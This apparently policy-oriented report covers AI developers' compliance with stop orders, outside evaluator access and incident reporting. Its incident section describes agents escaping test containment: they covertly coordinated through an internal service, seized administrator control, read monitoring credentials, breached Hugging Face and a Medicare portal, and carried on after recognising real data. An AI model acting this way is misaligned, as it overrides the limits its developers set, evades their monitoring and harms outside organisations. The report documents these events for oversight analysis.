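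Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had permits to operate driverless cars in October 2023, when one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them video of the crash only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it.

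The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company stopped at once in California, and two days later it paused its driverless cars across the country, which the DMV had no power to order. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business that December. Cruise obeyed a costly order immediately, but it had already given regulators an incomplete account of the crash that led to the order.

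### The cases compared

| Case | Authority and power | Response | What the authority did next | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars, December 2016 | California DMV; permit rules | Refused for a week | Revoked 16 registrations, and Uber stopped that day | Cars were visible on public roads |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Garante; GDPR | Blocked users in Italy in about a day | Set conditions; allowed a return after four weeks; later fined OpenAI | By trying the site; use of existing data was hidden |
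| Cruise's driverless cars, October 2023 | California DMV; permits | Full and immediate, then extended nationwide | Left the driverless permits suspended | Cars were visible on public roads |
| DeepSeek in Italy, January 2025 | Garante; GDPR | Denied that EU law applied; website stayed open | Opened an investigation | By trying the website and app stores |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, February 2025 | Privacy commission; recommendation | Suspended new downloads only | Allowed downloads again in late April | By looking in the app stores |
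| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 | Communications authorities; national blocks | Promised safety measures | Restored access within weeks and promised to keep watch | By testing Grok |
| Grok in California, January 2026 | Attorney general; letter citing state law | Partial: new limits that testers still got past | Had already opened an investigation | Company's confirmation; journalists' tests |
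| Grok in the Netherlands, March 2026 | Amsterdam court; privacy and civil law | Partial before the ruling; unclear after it | Set a penalty of €100,000 a day | Written confirmation; Offlimits' own tests |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department; export controls | Full, within five hours | Lifted the order after 18 days, with conditions | Customers lost access; internal use was hidden |
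| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House offices; no legal force | Limited the launch to about 20 companies | Tested the model; OpenAI released it after 13 days | Officials saw the customer list |

### Why some companies obeyed and others did not

Whether a demand is legally binding only partly explains whether companies comply. DeepSeek rejected a binding order in Italy but followed a recommendation in South Korea, and OpenAI accepted a non-binding request. What the authority could do next seems to matter more. Uber ignored a legal demand for a week, then stopped on the day its cars lost their registrations, because an unregistered car cannot lawfully be on the road at all. The threat of a lawsuit had not been enough, perhaps because Uber thought it could win or at least keep driving in the meantime.

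The AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS use fines and lawsuits, but DHS could not revoke a developer's licence because American AI developers do not need one to operate. If a company like Uber refused to comply, an official would have to wait for a judge. The closest equivalent to revoking a licence would be acting through the businesses a developer depends on, such as cloud providers, app stores and payment companies. British law lets Ofcom ask a court to require action from internet and payment providers in serious cases.

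A company's presence in a country also affects what an authority can do to it. DeepSeek had no offices in Italy and little to lose there. OpenAI had only a representative in the European Union, and no office, when the Garante issued its order in March 2023, but it obeyed, probably because it wanted European customers or expected to face European law for years. Presence can also result from willingness to comply, as when DeepSeek appointed its Korean representative. The issue hardly arises for an American agency dealing with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, since their headquarters and most of their executives are within reach of American courts. But a company that stops in one place may carry on in another, as Uber did when it moved to Arizona, and a federal order could push an American developer's work abroad.

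Companies tended to obey when doing so would do little harm to their business, though Cruise and Uber are exceptions. OpenAI lost one national market for four weeks in the Italian pause and 13 days to the GPT-5.6 request. Cruise, the main exception, obeyed even though it gave up nearly its whole business. It had little choice, because San Francisco police would easily have noticed driverless cars running without a permit, and General Motors had a much larger business to protect. Uber refused a demand that it could have met with little harm to its business. Part of what xAI stood to lose was a selling point, since Bonta's office said the company had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content.

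Visibility probably mattered in the Grok case. The number of sexualised images on Grok's public account fell sharply, while the chatbot kept making them in private conversations. This is consistent with a company fixing what outsiders can see. A more charitable explanation is that xAI dealt first with the most harmful images, since those on X reached the largest audience.

### How much a few cases can prove

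These ten episodes are not a representative sample, because they are well known for involving a public conflict or a famous product. If an official calls a developer and it quietly drops a feature, or quietly declines to, outsiders may never hear of it. The cases are also not independent. OpenAI appears twice, DeepSeek twice and Grok three times, and OpenAI's managers decided about GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline.

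Even a perfect record of compliance would prove little with so few cases. If developers in general refused 45% of stop orders, five developers chosen at random and given one order each would still all obey about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The real cases are weaker evidence than five randomly chosen ones would be, because most concerned privacy, sexual images or road safety. Only the two from June 2026 concerned dangers from a general-purpose model's capabilities, and neither involved an order to stop training or internal use.

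In the cases where an authority could quickly make it unlawful or impossible to continue a visible service, and the company's main business was within that authority's reach, the company (Uber, Cruise or Anthropic) stopped. Three companies are too few to show how often there would be exceptions, but their behavior suggests that a large American developer is less likely to defy an authority openly and for long than to delay, comply partially or stay silent about the facts.

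Nationality explains little of the variation. The fastest compliance and the most open refusal both came from American companies, and the one Chinese developer responded to Italy and South Korea in opposite ways within three weeks. None of the companies is European, so the cases cannot show whether a developer such as France's Mistral would treat an order from Brussels differently. They also do not show how Chinese developers respond to their own government, which has far more power over them than the Garante does.

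## What developers have promised and what outsiders have been allowed to see

Few developers have received a stop order, but most of the large ones have made public promises about safety and outside testing. The first of these promises came in 2023, so researchers have had time to compare them with what the companies did. If a company lets outsiders examine its models when no law requires it, that is some evidence that it would accept monitoring by an agency. The strength of this evidence depends on what the outsiders saw and who decided what to show them.

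### Scoring companies on their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. The commitments included letting outsiders attack their models to find flaws, sharing information about dangers with governments and protecting their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept these promises. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers independently scored each company on each one, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team discussed the rest.

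The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worse on several of the promises that matter most for monitoring. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. For protecting model weights it was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes add up to the lower figure.)

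A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish safety reports on their models, but not to publish how they kept their other commitments. A company with excellent security might not disclose the details, to avoid helping thieves. A company could also earn a point for a step that achieved little. Meta, for instance, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

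The White House created no mechanism for checking the commitments, and it was unclear how long they would last. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some of the 16 companies said after the 2024 election that they would keep their promises under a new president. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades companies on what experts think they should do, whether or not they have promised it. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gave seven outside experts the public documents and survey answers it had collected up to 3 June. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

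| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
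| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

By Wang and colleagues' count, Anthropic and OpenAI kept about four fifths of their 2023 promises, yet neither got better than a C+ from these experts. The two assessments used different methods and dates, but part of the gap probably reflects how little the companies had promised. The experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that developers pay some of the outside testers. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use. It disclosed that its staff had already been using the model widely for some time when outsiders finished testing it.

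The index shares the main weakness of the earlier study. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. The index also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. And the grades partly reflect the institute's own politics. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025.

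### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. The company promised to pause training if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place. Under this policy, it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter security and filters because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

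Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described the new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did.

The main reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to promise to stop by itself while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could achieve the strictest levels of security without government help.

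Even a stop order binding every developer would not answer the argument about measurement, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is too dangerous could sincerely dispute an agency's finding that it is. The change also shows how a voluntary promise can fail without anyone breaking it. Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause while its models were far from the limits it had set. When the promise became more burdensome, the company was free to rewrite it, and did so openly.

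Other developers besides Anthropic have weakened their commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. It reports that OpenAI's policy now lets the company adjust its safety requirements if competitors do not match them, that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Around mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each made this conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

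Anthropic expanded outside review in the same policy that dropped its promise to pause. It now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and has outsiders check some of those reports.

### What government testers see

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The developer decides which versions to hand over and when, and the testers choose their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors early copies of its o3 model saved during development, as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

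These tests include unreleased models, but they mostly cover products that a company is preparing to sell, so they show testers little of the many experimental systems that staff use every day. The two institutes published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but in other cases the public has learned the results mainly from the developer's system card, the document that a company publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks. OpenAI told the institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. The public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic.

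A developer can end this kind of testing by declining to supply its next model. Anthropic has a reason not to, because the Commerce Secretary has threatened to reconsider export controls if the company breaks its promises to cooperate. Other developers have no such condition in writing, but they know what happened to Anthropic.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The government has not published the framework's text, so outsiders do not know who chooses the versions and records that testers see, or whether anyone may publish the results. Because the access period ends with a release, the framework would give the government little access to a model that a company used only internally. Thirty days is also a short time to examine how a company trains and supervises its models,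 since one of the outside assessments planned at OpenAI will take four months.

The European AI Office has more power. In August 2026 it sent binding requests for information. Under the EU AI Act, the office chooses the questions, sets a deadline and can seek a fine if a company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can end the arrangement only by leaving the European market. But the Act mainly covers models on that market, so a company could dispute a question about a system it used only internally. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in the answers, and the public may never see the answers at all. The office also depends on what the company writes, unless it uses its separate power to evaluate the model.

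### METR's growing access

As far as the public record shows, private evaluators have seen more of the companies' internal systems than any government body has. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and whether they might escape human control. Its access was once informal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and others on trial procedures but did not yet have formal arrangements guaranteeing access.

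METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem, which companies usually hide from customers. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. It gave a general assurance that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

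Readers can learn from that assurance whether secrecy changed the result, but it cannot cover information METR never had. Each company itself selected its most capable internal model, and METR could not easily have discovered a better one that the company had not mentioned.

METR has also reviewed some of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. One review covered a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators also drew on evidence from their review of an earlier report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of that earlier report, a draft of the company's internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report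 along the lines anticipated in the updated version. An outsider's criticism seems to have changed what a company told the public. Still, METR was checking an argument that Anthropic had written, partly with material that Anthropic had supplied.

A harder case arose after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate, and they published their findings on 26 August. The investigation covered an internal model and events that embarrassed the company. OpenAI could have refused, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done, and METR described its own investigation as brief. By October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

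### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for using such evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. And a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Evaluators can study this problem more easily if they also see how the model behaved in training and in ordinary work.

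On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day.

Anthropic began about a month later. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team had six members, who could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The company also gave the team computers and a place to work.

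These terms allow METR to look for problems that Anthropic has not pointed out. Earlier evaluators had to ask for material, so they could not request documents they did not know existed. Access to the company's tools reduces this problem, but the team has only six people to follow the work of a very large company. The agreement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could narrow the access later, as it narrowed its promise to pause.

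Anthropic's other choices raise questions about independence. Its announcement names SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay it directly for its work. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in keeping the partnership. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing different terms with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

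### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to sign agreements. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI on what they may see, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". The evaluators therefore get access only for a defined project.

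Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has explained the terms of its access in the most detail. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI screens and approves the staff. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

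Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn of a serious fault it found in one of them. Transluce will send the full report, including any such findings, to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The published terms do not provide for sending the report to any government agency.

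Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It describes the pilot as a first step and expects broader access in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. Their access covers agreed models, periods and questions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

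*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule could prevent an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact, but it would also let OpenAI keep a true and damaging account out of a report if nobody had written the facts down.

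METR's agreement with OpenAI limits its first assessment to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training, so Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.

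Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise in September. He is right, judging by the published terms. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, which does not usually depend on a list of agreed questions. OpenAI might reply that it has called this a first phase, and that a company with valuable secrets has good reason to start with small projects. Its plans for 2027 should show whether the limits were temporary.

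OpenAI's treatment of its staff could also affect what evaluators learn. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information (reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But if employees think that helping an evaluator could get them fired, they may offer less than the agreements allow.

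### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
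- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any faults
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees repairs.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will examine. The auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's board. A conscientious board could use them to stop a dangerous model before any agency knew of it, but the accord does not give the government a right to see them.

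CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

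OpenAI has said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic has also linked its evaluators to the accord. Both may meet the first deadline largely with arrangements they already have. The deadline is a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Google and Meta had at least opened internal models to METR in the spring. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said xAI's safety policy included no audit or oversight body, so hiring a capable auditor with real access would be a considerable change for the company.

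### What has been delivered so far

The table separates access that outsiders have already had from access that companies have promised.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what outsiders see | Internal models | Publication | Can the developer end it? | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute tests | Developer supplies versions; testers choose methods | Some, usually before release | Some official reports; otherwise often the developer's summary | Yes | More than 40 CAISI evaluations by May |
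| Framework under the June executive order | Not public | Not public; access precedes release | Not public | Yes | Not publicly known |
| METR's exercise at four companies | Companies supplied models and records | Yes | Yes, with company approval of non-public details | Yes | Completed; report published |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI held the records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Completed; findings published in August |
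| European AI Office requests | The office | Open to legal dispute | Confidentiality rules apply | Only by leaving the EU market | Requests sent; answers not public |
| METR team at Anthropic | METR has broad access to internal tools | Yes | Yes, without an Anthropic veto | Yes | Access began in October |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI, within agreed projects | Yes | Yes, with redactions; Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models | Yes | Agreements signed; Transluce due to start in December |
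| White House accord | Company and the auditor it hires | Controls cover training as well as use | Reports go to a board committee | Yes | Dates agreed; first deadline 31 December |

Developers have given outsiders real access, and that access has grown quickly. At the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues' evidence ends, only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal testing agreements with the US government. By March 2026, four companies had given METR access to the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. But the completed work is mostly time-limited tests and investigations. Continuing access has barely begun, and Anthropic is the only developer known to have provided it on terms close to an employee's.

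In every American arrangement in the table, the developer also agreed to who the outsiders would be. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an agency could examine an incident that the company might prefer to keep private, using inspectors the company had not chosen. The European requests come closest to testing how developers respond to such scrutiny, but the developers' answers are confidential.

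## What incident reports show about noticing, telling and stopping

Outside evaluators mostly see what a developer has agreed in advance to show them, but developers don't choose what an accident reveals. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during tests and research, which their developers had not intended. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three companies blamed misconfigured test environments with live internet connections.

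The dates in these incident reports show how long each developer took to notice the problem, tell the people affected and the government, and stop the activity.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Told a government | Became public | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July, after earlier escapes from late May | Early signs around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July; recognised its own role on 20 July | 20 July | No date in OpenAI's chronology | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping tests on 19 July |
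| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 24 September | Apparently over before anyone noticed |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | None mentioned in Anthropic's account | 30 July | All cyber evaluations stopped on 23 July |
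| Google's Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September, after a press report | Unclear |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September | Apparently the same day |

Most of these dates come from the developers. Hugging Face and the Australian government have supplied some independent ones.

### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

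In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model that only a few of its own researchers used. The model's agents worked in a closed environment, where an internal service gave them approved software to download. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on this service, and later that they could use flaws in it to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists three occasions when staff saw part of this before the attack:

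- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alarm led responders to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** The service had crashed under the agents' activity. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials.

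OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them solve their test problems.

The decision of 27 June is especially informative because no agency, customer or journalist was pressing OpenAI at the time. Its staff knew that agents were misusing the network and let the test continue. They may have thought the behaviour was odd but contained, since the test was meant to show how well the models could hack. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

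Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The companies discovered on 20 July that they had been investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI had found some stolen credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

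A separate alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July had started OpenAI's investigation. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Five and a half hours is fast for people who have to work out what an alarm means, but slow compared with the speed at which the agents worked.

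Only OpenAI has described the missed warnings in detail. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, but all three warnings came before 7 July. The last two came while OpenAI was answering officials' questions about GPT-5.6 before the model's full release. OpenAI does not say in its chronology whether it told the officials about either warning.

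### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, has a public website with statistics on medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching this spending ran into blocks, found a way around them and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

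OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026). OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 55 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 before telling the agency.

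The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay and the way the government was notified unacceptable, and ordered an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the inquiry would examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

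On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six case reports, which did not include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", which gives the victim time to repair a flaw before other attackers hear of it. That is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but it does not explain why OpenAI took four weeks to warn the victim privately. Albanese said Sam Altman had admitted the company's procedures were not good enough.

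### Breaches that developers found only by searching

Anthropic moved much faster once it began to look. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It started on 23 July, found possible cases the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the organisations on 27 July, except for one that it had still not managed to reach when it published its account on 30 July.

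In each of these tests, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the site's security tools removed it.

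The earliest incidents date from April, so between 85 and 114 days passed before Anthropic identified them. The records already existed, and a search found the cases in about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed anything, so without the search these breaches might never have been discovered.

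Watching single actions can also miss a problem that builds up over hours. OpenAI made this point in July, after one of its long-running models kept trying where earlier models had given up, and spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment to submit work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Google and Meta confirmed their cases only after journalists had reported them. Google's case involved a test of its Gemini model in May, and the company confirmed it in September. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named that company, so others cannot easily check its account.

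Anthropic's search suggests that incident reports are useful beyond the case they describe. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for breaches of its own, and it found three within three days.

### The 15-day rule applied to these cases

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", which could exempt four of the five cases from its 15-day reporting rule. The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches and Google's case all began in tests, and OpenAI called the Medicare work an "internal evaluation".

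If the exclusion did not apply, the result in the Hugging Face case would depend on when OpenAI became "aware":

- If it was aware on 27 June, its report was due on 12 July, while the attack was still going on.
- If it was aware on 5 July, the report was due on 20 July, a day before OpenAI's public announcement.
- If it was aware only on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August, and OpenAI's announcement came two weeks before that.

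OpenAI would have good reason to argue for the last date. Its evidence that senior staff did not understand the earlier signs would support that argument, because the bill does not say whose knowledge counts as the company's. A stricter rule would count the time from when any employee knew, but it might lead companies to send DHS every strange log entry.

The Medicare breach is the clearest violation. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August. If OpenAI had told DHS on the day it told Services Australia, the report would have been at least 14 days late. The maximum fine for 14 days is $28 million, about 25% of OpenAI's average daily revenue in the third quarter. A report filed on time would still have gone to DHS, which would then have had to decide whether to warn the Australian government.

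Anthropic would have met the deadline easily, since it identified its incidents on 24 July and published them six days later. Whether Google would have met it depends on when it noticed the breach. If Google knew in May and told no agency until September, it would have been months late.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September is the least likely to fall under the exclusion, because it happened in training rather than in a test. A research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed this within five days, so it could have met a deadline of 5 October. The company might still have argued that the bill did not cover an unreleased model, or that a brief internet connection was not a loss of control.

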